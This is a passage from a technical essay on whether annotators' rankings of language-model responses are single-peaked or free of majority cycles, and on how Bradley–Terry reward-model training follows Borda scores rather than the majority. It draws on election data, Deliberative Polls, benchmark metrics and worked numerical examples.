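With complete rankings, she could count the majorities and look for a cycle. The axis is more useful for predicting votes she hasn't held. In the earlier search among eight responses, 62 per cent of annotators preferred response 4 to 5, and 60 per cent preferred 4 to 3. Anyone who fits the axis and prefers 4 to 5 also prefers 4 to 6, 7 and 8. So if 5 per cent deviate from it, at least 57 per cent of all annotators prefer 4 to each of those responses. By the same reasoning, at least 55 per cent prefer 4 to 1 and to 2. Response 4 remains the winner as long as fewer than 10 per cent deviate.

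These limits are for the worst case, in which all the deviants shift the result in the same direction. In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi simulated groups with randomly drawn rankings of three alternatives. The majority was consistent more often when a larger share of the rankings fitted one axis. It was also more likely to be consistent in larger groups, and almost certain to be in very large ones.

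Niemi didn't give a theoretical explanation for this result. Later work did, by cancelling opposite rankings. This leaves every margin unchanged because the two annotators disagree on every pair. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators are spread evenly over the four rankings that fit the axis R, C, P, and the other 20 over the two that don't.

| Ranking | Annotators | Opposite ranking | Annotators | Left after cancelling |
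|---|---|---|---|---|
| R ≻ C ≻ P | 20 | P ≻ C ≻ R | 20 | None |
| C ≻ R ≻ P | 20 | P ≻ R ≻ C | 10 | 10 with C first |
| C ≻ P ≻ R | 20 | R ≻ P ≻ C | 10 | 10 with C first |

The remaining annotators all rank C first, so C beats both other responses by 60 to 40 and there is no cycle. In a random sample from a population with these shares, a cycle can arise only if chance reverses one of those two majorities, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. The later work extends the result to any number of alternatives, provided that the group is large relative to that number. But the result depends on how the rankings are spread. In Dora's group of 101, the majorities form a cycle even though 99 per cent of rankings fit the axis.

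Paraphrases can make a profile only nearly single-peaked, but this is harmless. If every annotator ranks two responses next to each other, in either order, the developer can treat them as one response when she looks for an axis. The two annotators who ranked R ≻ W ≻ C ≻ P and P ≻ W ≻ C ≻ R had no common axis, but both put W next to C. With W and C merged, their rankings fit. If merging such pairs makes a profile single-peaked and the number of annotators is odd, majority voting still produces a ranking of all the original responses. Each merged pair takes one place in the ranking, and a majority vote between its two responses decides their order. Merging three responses is less safe, because majority votes between them could form a cycle.

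### Consistent majorities without an axis

Amartya Sen's 1966 value restriction is the weakest of the standard conditions. It requires that among any three responses, at least one is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked last. The earlier rankings R ≻ C ≻ P, P ≻ C ≻ R and R ≻ P ≻ C are not single-peaked on any axis, but no annotator ranks C first, so they satisfy value restriction, which is enough to rule out a cycle.

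To see why, suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Any two majorities share an annotator, so someone must rank x ≻ y ≻ z, someone else y ≻ z ≻ x and a third person z ≻ x ≻ y. Each response is then first, second and last in somebody's ranking, which value restriction forbids.

Elkind and colleagues show that if annotators may choose freely from a list of permitted rankings, the list must be value-restricted for the majority to be consistent in every odd-sized group. The longest value-restricted list is only modestly longer than the longest single-peaked one, with 9 rankings instead of 8 for four responses and 20 instead of 16 for five. A developer who relies on value restriction instead of single-peakedness loses the axis, and with it the median peak and the halving search.

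Rankings are group-separable if every set of two or more responses can be split into two groups such that each annotator ranks all of one group above all of the other. This condition suits annotators who decide in stages. Suppose the responses are a short refusal, a long refusal, a short answer and a long answer. Each annotator first decides whether the chatbot should answer, then which length she prefers for refusals and for answers. Any of the four responses can come last, so the annotators may have no common axis. But a majority vote settles whether answers rank above refusals, and another settles the order within each group, so an odd number of annotators always produces a consistent ranking.

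Single-crossing rankings, which put the annotators in a line instead of the responses, don't need an axis either. Three annotators, ordered from the most cautious to the most frank, might rank:

- R ≻ C ≻ P
- P ≻ R ≻ C
- P ≻ C ≻ R

Each response is ranked last by some annotator, so the rankings are not single-peaked on any axis. The majority ranking, P ≻ R ≻ C, is the middle annotator's ranking, as it is in every single-crossing profile with an odd number of annotators. In a single-peaked profile, the majority ranking may match nobody's. A single-crossing profile can contain at most 37 different rankings of nine responses, compared with 256 for a profile that is single-peaked on a given axis. Finding the fewest annotators to delete to make a profile single-crossing takes polynomial time, but finding the fewest responses to delete is NP-complete. The reverse is true for single-peakedness.

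The axis can also branch into a tree. Rankings are single-peaked on a tree if they are single-peaked along every path through it. With an odd number of annotators, there is still a Condorcet winner. Since a tree has no loops, some response must beat all its neighbours. Anyone who prefers that response to a neighbour also prefers it to everything beyond that neighbour, so the response beats all the others too.

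Only the winner is certain, however. Put the hedged answer C at the centre of a tree, with R, P and W on separate branches, and suppose three annotators rank:

- C ≻ R ≻ P ≻ W
- C ≻ P ≻ W ≻ R
- C ≻ W ≻ R ≻ P

C wins every pairwise vote, but the other three responses form a cycle. This is enough to pick the best response but not to train a reward model, which has to score all four. The guarantee of a winner also depends on the developer sampling a hedged answer such as C, because the other three responses have no winner among themselves.

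### Near-fits with missing comparisons

None of these conditions solves the problem of missing votes. Fishburn's five annotators have a majority cycle, but filling in two missing comparisons gives rankings that are single-peaked, value-restricted, group-separable and single-crossing. So a developer can't rule out a cycle because some completion satisfies one of the conditions. The conditions can also be harder to check than single-peakedness. For rankings with ties, a computer can test in polynomial time whether some completion is single-peaked, but Elkind and colleagues report that deciding whether one is single-crossing is NP-complete.

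Distances are also harder to compute from scattered comparisons. Deciding whether the distance from single-peakedness is zero is NP-complete, so finding the distance is NP-hard for every measure in the table, including deleting responses. If the axis is given, the developer can still count the annotators whose answers contain a valley.

That count is only a lower bound on the number of deviants, because missing comparisons can hide a valley. The margin rule requires an upper bound, so a developer who used the count instead might trust majorities that are too narrow.

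A researcher can put an upper limit on the share of annotators who deviate from single-peakedness by asking a random subset to rank every response. If she chooses the axis in advance and 60 such annotators all fit it, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the population deviate. The other annotators can then judge randomly assigned pairs. If fewer than 5 per cent do deviate and the population's true majorities are all above 52.5 per cent, those majorities contain no cycle. With enough labels on each pair, the recorded majorities will match them.

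## What do real rankings and annotation data show?

No one appears to have published a test of whether people's rankings of language-model responses are single-peaked. The nearest evidence comes from elections, groups of citizens debating policy, and benchmark scores. These rankings seldom fit one axis exactly unless they are almost identical, although majority voting usually still produces a winner. Most public annotation datasets can't be used to test for single-peakedness, because they record only one comparison or one best choice from each person.

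### Elections, films and fighters

Real rankings are rarely single-peaked. Fitzsimmons and Lackner found no single-peaked profiles among their 379 from PrefLib. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* reports only 79 single-peaked elections among 6,000 from 12 sources, including sports results, music charts and city rankings. Each election had 30 votes on 15 candidates. All but two of the 79 came from weekly rankings of fighters in the Ultimate Fighting Championship, which change little from week to week. The researchers also drew the 30 votes with replacement from an average of about 17 weeks, so many votes were exact copies. The votes in the single-peaked elections fitted an axis because they hardly disagreed. In 86 per cent of these elections, the average vote differed from the best compromise ranking on fewer than 1.7 of the 105 pairs of candidates.

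Most of the other elections were far from single-peaked. In about half of the 6,000 elections, making the remaining votes single-peaked would require deleting 23 or more of the 30 votes. But this is a strict test with 15 candidates, because only about one in 80 million possible rankings is single-peaked on a given axis, compared with one in three for four candidates. The votes are also mostly results and statistics, not people's stated preferences.

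Rankings that people chose themselves don't fit much better. The same paper reports three earlier findings:

- In two sets of more than 10,000 ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates, more than 95 per cent of voters would have to be deleted.
- Five-candidate elections for president of the American Psychological Association showed no sign of single-peakedness or similar conditions.
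- Of the three- and four-film elections that a researcher built from Netflix ratings, 0.03 per cent were single-peaked.

The Netflix elections have about as many films as a typical prompt has responses, but they have far more voters. Rankings of three films can't all be single-peaked on the same axis if each film is some voter's least favourite, which is almost certain to happen in a large electorate. For large groups, the share of people whose rankings fit the best axis is more informative than whether everyone's do.

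### Groups that talk before they vote

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) measured that share in nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. The nine polls covered thirteen issues, such as how Texas should generate electricity and whether Australia should become a republic.

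The table shows the average share of participants whose rankings fitted the best axis. The "minimum" is the share guaranteed to fit the best axis however people rank the options, as long as there are no ties.

| Issues | Options | Minimum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that had received little public attention | 4 | 33.3% | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| Three that had received some | 4 or 5 | 33.3% or 13.3% | 30.8% | 42.4% |
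| Three that had received a lot | 3 | 66.7% | 75.1% | 74.5% |

Across all thirteen issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. Agreement on the best option rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average, so the participants did not simply come to agree with one another.

List and colleagues think that discussion gives people a shared way of describing the choice. Participants might notice that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They then have an axis from cheap to clean, and can disagree about which point on it is best. As this explanation predicts, the share whose rankings fit a common axis rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend and by 5 points among those who knew less. The alternative explanation, that people adopted rankings from politicians they trust,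 wouldn't account for this difference.

Annotators usually work alone, so the "before" column represents them better. For four options, it suggests that roughly half of them might share an axis. If the other half deviate, the margin rule from the previous section gives no guarantee for majorities below 75 per cent. That rule assumes the worst case, though, and a million random profiles that List and colleagues generated support the more optimistic results of Niemi's simulations.

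The figures may also understate how many participants were possibly single-peaked. Many were indifferent between some options, and the definition that List and colleagues use counts certain ties as violations.

### Benchmark metrics as voters

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ran a much larger test on rankings of language models, with metrics in place of voters. Their main data come from HELM, a framework for evaluating models, and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. For each subject, every metric yields a ranking of the models. Four of the metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in a correct answer. The other two measure efficiency, one by running time and the other by output length.

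The researchers took 83 sets of three to nine models and every combination of three or more metrics, which gave 198,702 profiles. They broke ties alphabetically and tried every possible axis. The table shows the results for combinations of three metrics. The last row is for random rankings of the same sets of models.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majority is a consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
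| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |
| Random rankings | 46.13% | 80–83% |

Three accuracy metrics nearly always fit an axis because they measure the same thing and so give nearly the same ranking. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, the majority ranking follows the accuracy metrics whenever they agree, so it is close to a ranking by accuracy alone.

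Only the third combination involves much real conflict. Its rankings are single-peaked less often than random ones, and its majorities are consistent about as often as those from random rankings. Gordienko and colleagues report that three random rankings give a consistent majority 94.4 per cent of the time for three models and 67.6 per cent for five. A hand count gives 83.0 per cent for four models. Of the 83 sets, 78 contain three, four or five models, so the average for random rankings must be between 80 and 83 per cent, a range that includes the 80.84 per cent in the table.

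The exam in formal logic shows what can go wrong:

- Accuracy: GPT-4 ≻ Qwen1.5 ≻ GPT-3.5
- Running time: Qwen1.5 ≻ GPT-3.5 ≻ GPT-4
- Output length: GPT-3.5 ≻ GPT-4 ≻ Qwen1.5

These are the rankings of Ada, Ben and Dora with the names changed, so they produce the same cycle. Conflicting metrics don't always produce a cycle. On the exam about human ageing, three models each come first on one metric, but the rankings are single-peaked and one version of GPT-4 beats each of the others by two metrics to one. Of the 760 profiles in which accuracy, time and length each favour a different model, about a third meet at least one of the tested conditions that guarantee a consistent majority.

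They also tested two collections of results for older machine-learning methods. In PMLB, with six methods ranked on three related measures of accuracy and robustness, 7 of 63 datasets (11 per cent) were single-peaked, compared with 2.4 per cent expected from random rankings of the same size. In OpenML, with seven methods ranked on accuracy and two running times, none of 80 datasets was single-peaked. This is only weak evidence against single-peakedness, since random rankings would be expected to produce just 0.3 single-peaked datasets out of 80.

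### A diagnostic for choosing a winner

Gordienko and colleagues turn their tests into a procedure for people who design benchmarks. It begins by converting each metric's scores into a ranking and checking three conditions, any one of which is enough for a consistent majority when the number of metrics is odd. The rankings may be single-peaked, they may be group-separable, or every two of them may differ on at most one pair. If none of these holds, the designer continues as follows:

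1. Count the majorities. If they form a consistent ranking anyway, report it.
2. If they don't, check whether one model still beats all the others.
3. If no model does, find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Use this group as a shortlist and choose from it by whatever matters most for the application, such as accuracy.

Most of the results on OpenML come from the later steps. Only 4 of the 80 datasets meet any of the three conditions, but 40 have a consistent majority ranking. Another 21 have a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 yield a shortlist shorter than the full list.

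The designer should also check how easily the result changes. When the researchers resampled the exam questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87 per cent of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76 per cent.

A developer with complete rankings from annotators could use the same procedure. She could start by counting majorities, because the counts would show directly whether the result is consistent, while the three conditions only explain why a result is consistent. A shortlist would be less useful to her than to a benchmark designer, since a reward model has to score every response.

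### Has anyone measured a majority cycle?

No study seems to have counted majority cycles among people who judged the same language-model responses. Several results resemble such counts but measure something else.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves a lower bound on the chance of a cycle. The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three or four. Each group has at least some fixed chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that no group contains one shrinks as responses are added. If three annotators rank at random, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, so the chance of a cycle among nine responses is at least 1 − (17/18)³, or 16 per cent. The true figure is 86 per cent, according to the random baseline that Gordienko and colleagues computed. Both figures assume random rankings, and real annotators agree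 far more often.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trains a model on cyclic preferences that the researchers constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses separately for honesty, helpfulness and two other qualities. They selected sets of responses in which, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. Each quality by itself ranks the responses consistently, and the cycles come from switching qualities between pairs. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often a majority of people would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

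Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 exam subjects, but they searched every set of three models with complete data, trying 20 combinations of three metrics on each set.

The best evidence about people comes from elections, where cycles at the top are uncommon. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* cites a study in which 6.7 per cent of the elections in one dataset had no Condorcet winner, and fewer than 0.3 per cent in each of the others. In the paper's own 6,000 elections, 86 per cent had a Condorcet winner, and another 8 per cent had a candidate that tied with at least one rival but lost to none. The share with a Condorcet winner was lowest, at 37 per cent, in elections based on 12 statistics about the quality of life in cities. An election with a Condorcet winner can still have cycles among the other candidates, which would matter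 to a reward model. Still, hardly any of these electorates were single-peaked, so a failed axis test is not a sign that majorities are cyclic.

### Reasons to expect an axis

Some differences between responses are matters of degree, such as length, caution or political leaning, and most people have a preferred point on each scale. In the Deliberative Polls, the share of rankings fitting one axis rose most on an issue of this kind. Participants considered how far neighbouring towns should have to share tax revenue, with options ranging from full local control to compulsory sharing.

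Ideal-point models make this idea precise. They rank responses by their distance from each person's ideal, which gives single-peaked rankings if the responses and ideals all lie on one line. PAL, a method for training reward models on the judgements of people who disagree, uses ideal points in a space with many dimensions, but even two dimensions are enough to lose this guarantee. Suppose three responses differ in both caution and length and form a triangle. For each pair of responses, the points equally distant from both form a line. The three lines cross at one point and divide the plane into six regions, one for each possible ranking. If people's ideals are spread over all six regions, each response is somebody's least favourite, and no axis makes all the rankings single-peaked. A good fit for a model with many dimensions is therefore not evidence of a shared axis.

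Annotators who care about two qualities may not share an axis, but their majority preferences can still be consistent. Suppose everyone agrees that the refusal (R) scores 10 for safety and 0 for usefulness, the plain answer (P) scores 0 and 10, and the hedged answer (C) scores 4 and 4. Annotators differ only in the weight t, between 0 and 1, that they give to safety, and usefulness gets the remaining 1 − t. The total scores are 10t for R, 4 for C and 10(1 − t) for P.

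| Weight on safety | Ranked last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | R |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | C |
| Above 0.6 | P |

If the group includes people from all three rows, no axis makes all their rankings single-peaked. The rankings are still single-crossing, because the difference between any two total scores changes at a constant rate as t rises, so each pair of responses swaps places at most once. With an odd number of annotators, the majority ranking is therefore that of the person with the median weight. The same reasoning applies to PAL if each person's ideal point is a mixture of the same two prototypes, because all the ideal points then lie on one line.

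If the hedged answer scored 6 and 6 instead, it would never come last, so the axis R, C, P would fit every annotator's ranking. Whether annotators share an axis can therefore depend on how good the hedged answer is.

### Reasons to doubt it

With three qualities, even the single-crossing guarantee fails. If one person cares only about accuracy, another only about speed and a third only about brevity, their majority preferences among the models in the formal logic exam would form a cycle. Real responses differ in many more ways, and some of the differences are errors rather than matters of taste. If the hedged answer about ibuprofen gives the wrong dose, nearly everyone will rank it last, so it can no longer be in the middle of the axis. On another prompt, the frank answer might contain the mistake. Each prompt could still have its own axis, but a developer who pools prompts by labelling the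 responses as cautious, hedged and frank would find many rankings that are not single-peaked.

Annotators' answers may also be too unstable to have any consistent shape, single-peaked or otherwise. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (20 per cent) differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

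They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts said the same thing in different words, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety systems as maximally harmful in one wording and gave it zero in another.

Swings of that size can easily create a valley. Suppose an annotator normally rates R at 50, C at 60 and P at 40, which is single-peaked. If her rating of C falls by 25 points, it drops below both others. A developer would then count her as a deviant, although her usual opinion fits the axis.

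Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it when hiring and has to repeat some questions to detect it.

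The way a developer asks the question can affect the answers too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that interface design and other interventions can push people towards the preference model a developer assumes. An interface that displays responses from "most cautious" to "most frank" might therefore produce single-peaked rankings that the same people wouldn't give if they saw the responses in random order. That would be harmless if the labels helped annotators to think, as the weekend discussions seem to have done in the Deliberative Polls. But the developer couldn't tell from the rankings alone whether the labels had helped. She could show the labels to a random half of the annotators and compare the two groups.

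Preferences collected from a language model instead of people can also reflect several orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. A mixture of several orderings often predicted a model's choices better than one ordering did. This was true of some models even for the half-lives of isotopes, which have a correct ranking, so several orderings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values.

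### Which annotation datasets could support a test?

According to *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), preference data conventionally consist of one person's single choice between two responses. Such data can never show that people don't share an axis, and they are least informative where people disagree most. In a sample of 150 examples from six datasets, reviewers judged that 106 prompts had more than one correct answer. On those prompts, a popular reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with estimates of what people in general would prefer, compared with 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer.

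Newer datasets often collect several opinions on each prompt, but rarely in a form that could reveal a violation of single-peakedness. In MultiPref, four people judge each pair of responses, and in HelpSteer3 at least three do, but each person sees only two responses to a prompt. OpenAssistant, a dataset built by volunteers, comes closer because several people rank the same set of replies. However, its main public release merges their rankings into one, so it lacks the individual rankings needed for the test.

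| Dataset | What each person provides | People per set | Can it rule out every axis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | One comparison | 1 | No |
| HelpSteer3, MultiPref | One graded comparison | 3 or more | No |
| Community Alignment | Best of four | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | No |
| PRISM | Ratings of up to four responses | 1 | No, but it can test an axis named in advance |
| OpenAssistant | A ranking of several replies | Several | Yes, if the separate rankings are available |
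| PluriHarms | Harm ratings of many prompts | Nearly 100 on some prompts | Yes, but for prompts, not responses |
| Chatbot Arena | Fewer than three comparisons on average | Thousands of users, one shared set of models | Possibly, from win rates between models |

PRISM could still help test for single-peakedness, even though it has only one person per prompt. A researcher could score each response for caution or length without looking at the ratings, order the responses by that score, and count how often a participant's ratings have no valley. For a prompt with four responses and no tied ratings, a random ranking would have no valley a third of the time. A much higher rate over thousands of prompts would be evidence that people judge responses along that dimension. It would not show whether different people would agree on one prompt, and some of the fit could come from everyone preferring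 longer answers.

Repeating Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people with one extra question would give a more direct answer. The survey uses sets of three responses designed to lie along an axis, and the new question would ask each person which response is worst. Anyone who names the middle one has a ranking that doesn't fit the intended axis, and about a third of people would name it if they answered at random. If 10 per cent of 1,000 people named the middle response for a given prompt, the estimated range for the true share would be about 8 to 12 per cent. Asking some participants again a few weeks later would show how many of these rankings were lasting opinions.

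## Does reward-model training follow the majority?

Standard reward-model training can go against the majority even when every annotator gives a complete ranking and all the rankings are single-peaked on one axis. It orders responses by Borda score, a response's average win rate against the other candidates. A compromise response can therefore score higher than one that most annotators rank first. A developer can follow the majority instead by collecting several labels on each pair and training only on the majority's choice.

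### When scores can match every majority

For a reward model to capture annotators' preferences, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* requires only that, in every pair, the response the majority prefers has the higher score, by any margin. If no pair is tied, such scores exist unless there is a Condorcet cycle, because without one the developer can score each response by the number of others it beats.

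The paper's proof that cycles are almost certain in large sets assumes that annotators draw their rankings from a Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks her first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then her second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With at least three annotators and weights that stay between fixed limits, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

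The limits on the weights keep every ranking of any three responses possible. If no weight is more than twice another, for example, each of the six rankings has a probability of at least 1 in 12. Single-peaked annotators never rank the middle response of the three last, so a Luce model can't describe them. An odd number of single-peaked annotators never produces a majority cycle, however large the set of responses.

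Cycles can be uncommon in small sets even without an axis. When the researchers randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6 per cent of the populations had a cycle.

### Why training follows the Borda score

Scores that match every majority may exist without training finding them. To see what training finds, suppose that the developer knows the true win rates, compares every pair equally often, and can give each response any score. If she raises r(x) slightly, the Bradley–Terry loss changes at a rate proportional to the sum, over all other responses y, of

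σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x≻y).

At the minimum this sum is zero for every x, so

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x≻y).

The right-hand side is m − 1 times the Borda score of x, and the left-hand side is the fitted model's prediction of that total. If we add ½ to both sides to count a comparison of x with itself, the left-hand sum runs over all m responses for every x. The sum is then the same increasing function of r(x) for every x, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

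Halpern and colleagues give a version of this proof and trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking tournament players, which predates Bradley and Terry's paper.

### Three annotators against two

Suppose three annotators rank R ≻ C ≻ P, where R is refusal, and two rank C ≻ P ≻ R. All five rankings are single-peaked on the axis R, C, P. R beats each of the other responses by three votes to two, and the majority ranking is R ≻ C ≻ P.

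| Response | Majority contests won | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| P | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Training puts the hedged answer (C) first because it beats the plain answer (P) unanimously, while refusal beats P by only 60 to 40. The fitted model gets the total for each response right by getting the individual pairs wrong:

| Pair | Real win rate | Fitted win rate |
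|---|---|---|
| R over C | 60% | 42% |
| R over P | 60% | 78% |
| C over P | 100% | 82% |

More labels or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact win rates and the rewards that minimise the loss. The two orders would agree if the win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the test on win rates showed that a single-peaked population can't have such win rates when four or more responses have distinct scores.

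The first choice of a larger majority can also lose. If a share p of annotators rank R ≻ C ≻ P and the rest rank C ≻ P ≻ R, the Borda scores of R and C are p and 1 − p/2, so C comes first whenever p is below two thirds. With m responses, suppose a share p of annotators rank them from left to right along the axis, while the rest start from the second response, continue to the right and put the leftmost one last. The second response then has the highest Borda score whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. With nine responses, training can therefore rank another response above the first choice of 88 per cent of annotators.

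A Condorcet winner never comes last in the Borda ranking. It wins more than half the votes against every alternative, so its Borda score is above one half, which is always the average score.

The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, the trained language model produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward. β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the model would give the hedged answer 51 per cent of the time and refuse 38 per cent. With β = 10, it would give the hedged answer 95 per cent of the time.

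In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the same pattern of preferences on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using colours instead of answers. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated people, 60 per cent of whom had the same favourite colour. After standard training, the model named the compromise colour almost every time. When they left out the colour corresponding to P and repeated the training, the model named the majority's favourite.

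### Compromise or majority

Some developers might prefer the Borda result. In the five-annotator example, nobody ranks the hedged answer last, while two people rank refusal last. If each step down a ranking reduces an annotator's satisfaction by the same amount, the response with the highest Borda score also gives the highest total satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. Borda also ranks the responses when majorities form a cycle, although the responses may tie, as they do for Ada, Ben and Dora.

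But the comparisons don't show how strongly the annotators prefer one answer to another. The three who favour refusal may think that both other answers could harm someone, while the two who favour the hedge may hardly care which answer is chosen. A broadly acceptable answer can also be bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of this loss, not only because of safety training.

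Annotators can also gain under Borda by lying in a way that can't change the median peak. If two of the three annotators who favour refusal falsely ranked the hedged answer last, its Borda score would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and refusal would win with 0.6.

The majority's choice between refusal and the hedge also doesn't depend on which other responses the developer sampled, but the Borda order does. Without P, refusal would win 60–40 under either rule. Including P puts the hedge ahead under Borda, even though every annotator thinks P is worse than the hedge.

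Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose the developer samples several versions of the refusal, and annotators split evenly between any two of them. With two versions, the hedged answer still comes first. With three, it ties with the refusals, and with four, the refusals come first, although no annotator has changed their mind about refusing. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so that four versions of a refusal together count about as much as one. To use it, the developer has to choose how to measure the similarity between responses.

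The order that training produces also depends on the number of labels on each pair. In the original example with three responses, suppose the developer collects k times as many comparisons of R with C as of each other pair. The fitted rewards of R and C are equal at k = 2, and refusal comes first when k is larger. Collecting extra labels on the closest contests may therefore change the order, even if the estimated win rates stay the same.

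### Training on the majority's choice

To follow the majority, the developer can replace all the labels on a pair with one label that records which response the majority preferred. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that the Bradley–Terry loss then ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority, which is the Copeland rule. The derivation is the same as before, except that each win rate on the right-hand side of the equation is now 0 or 1, so the sum counts wins.

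If an odd number of annotators give complete single-peaked rankings, the Copeland ranking is the majority ranking, so training on majority labels would put refusal first in the example.

Training a reward model on majority labels is similar to picking a Copeland winner, but training on everyone's separate labels gives the Borda order instead. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the Copeland comparison to reward-model training in general, which is too broad.

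When a reward model is trained on majority labels, its best-fitting scores can be infinite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a response that wins every comparison has an infinite best-fitting score. More generally, finite best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If the majority labels form a consistent ranking, no chain leads from a lower response to a higher one, so the scores always diverge. The training loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores grow.

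A penalty on large scores solves this. If the developer adds (λ/2)·Σ r(x)² to the loss, the condition at the minimum becomes

λr(x) + Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = number of majority wins of x.

The left-hand side still increases with r(x), so the order is still the Copeland order. The scores in the example are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76 with λ = 0.1, and about 3.4, 0 and −3.4 with λ = 0.01. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes another remedy, equivalent to giving every item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss.

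The sizes of these scores reflect the penalty more than the annotators' opinions, because a 51–49 majority and a unanimous one produce the same label. The labels therefore omit the size of the majority, which a developer needs if she wants the reward model to predict how many people will agree with a choice. She also has to choose the penalty carefully, because the gaps between scores affect how much the language model changes in the next stage.

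### One label is not a majority

Xiao and colleagues also prove that when each pair has exactly one label and the majorities are consistent, ordinary training agrees with every majority. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. But with one label per pair, each "majority" is the one person who judged that pair, and she may disagree with most of the population.

Suppose a different person judges each pair, drawn at random from a large population with the same proportions as the five annotators. Everyone prefers C to P, and in each of the other two pairs the person chooses refusal with probability 0.6.

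| What the three labels show | Probability |
|---|---|
| R beats both others, as in the population | 36% |
| C beats both others | 40% |
| A cycle | 24% |

A reward model that matched these labels exactly would still rank refusal first on only 36 per cent of such prompts. Across thousands of similar prompts, the single labels average out to the population's win rates, so a reward model that treats those prompts alike would move back towards the Borda order.

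With five labels per pair, the recorded majorities match the population's on all three pairs about 47 per cent of the time. The developer needs 205 labels per pair, by the formula for randomly assigned pairs, to be 95 per cent sure that all three match. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires many more labelers than current datasets have. Far fewer labels are enough when the majority is large, so a developer could use the method only for prompts on which she can collect enough labels to identify the majority reliably.

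### Scores built from shared features

So far, each response could have any score. A real reward model computes every score from the response's text with the same parameters, so it can also score responses nobody has judged. Researchers often study a simple version where the score is a weighted sum of fixed numerical features.

Such a model may be unable to represent the majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of that feature. If the feature is a response's position on the axis of caution, the reward model cannot rank the hedged answer in the middle first, although many single-peaked annotators do. Adding the square of the position as a second feature fixes this, because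 a score such as 2x − x² peaks at the middle position, x = 1.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a linear reward model can reverse even a unanimous preference when the right ranking is available. The paper's example has three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. Most annotators rank a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the rest rank c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. The next table gives a numerical version of this example, with 60 per cent of annotators in the first group.

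| Response | First feature | Second feature | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

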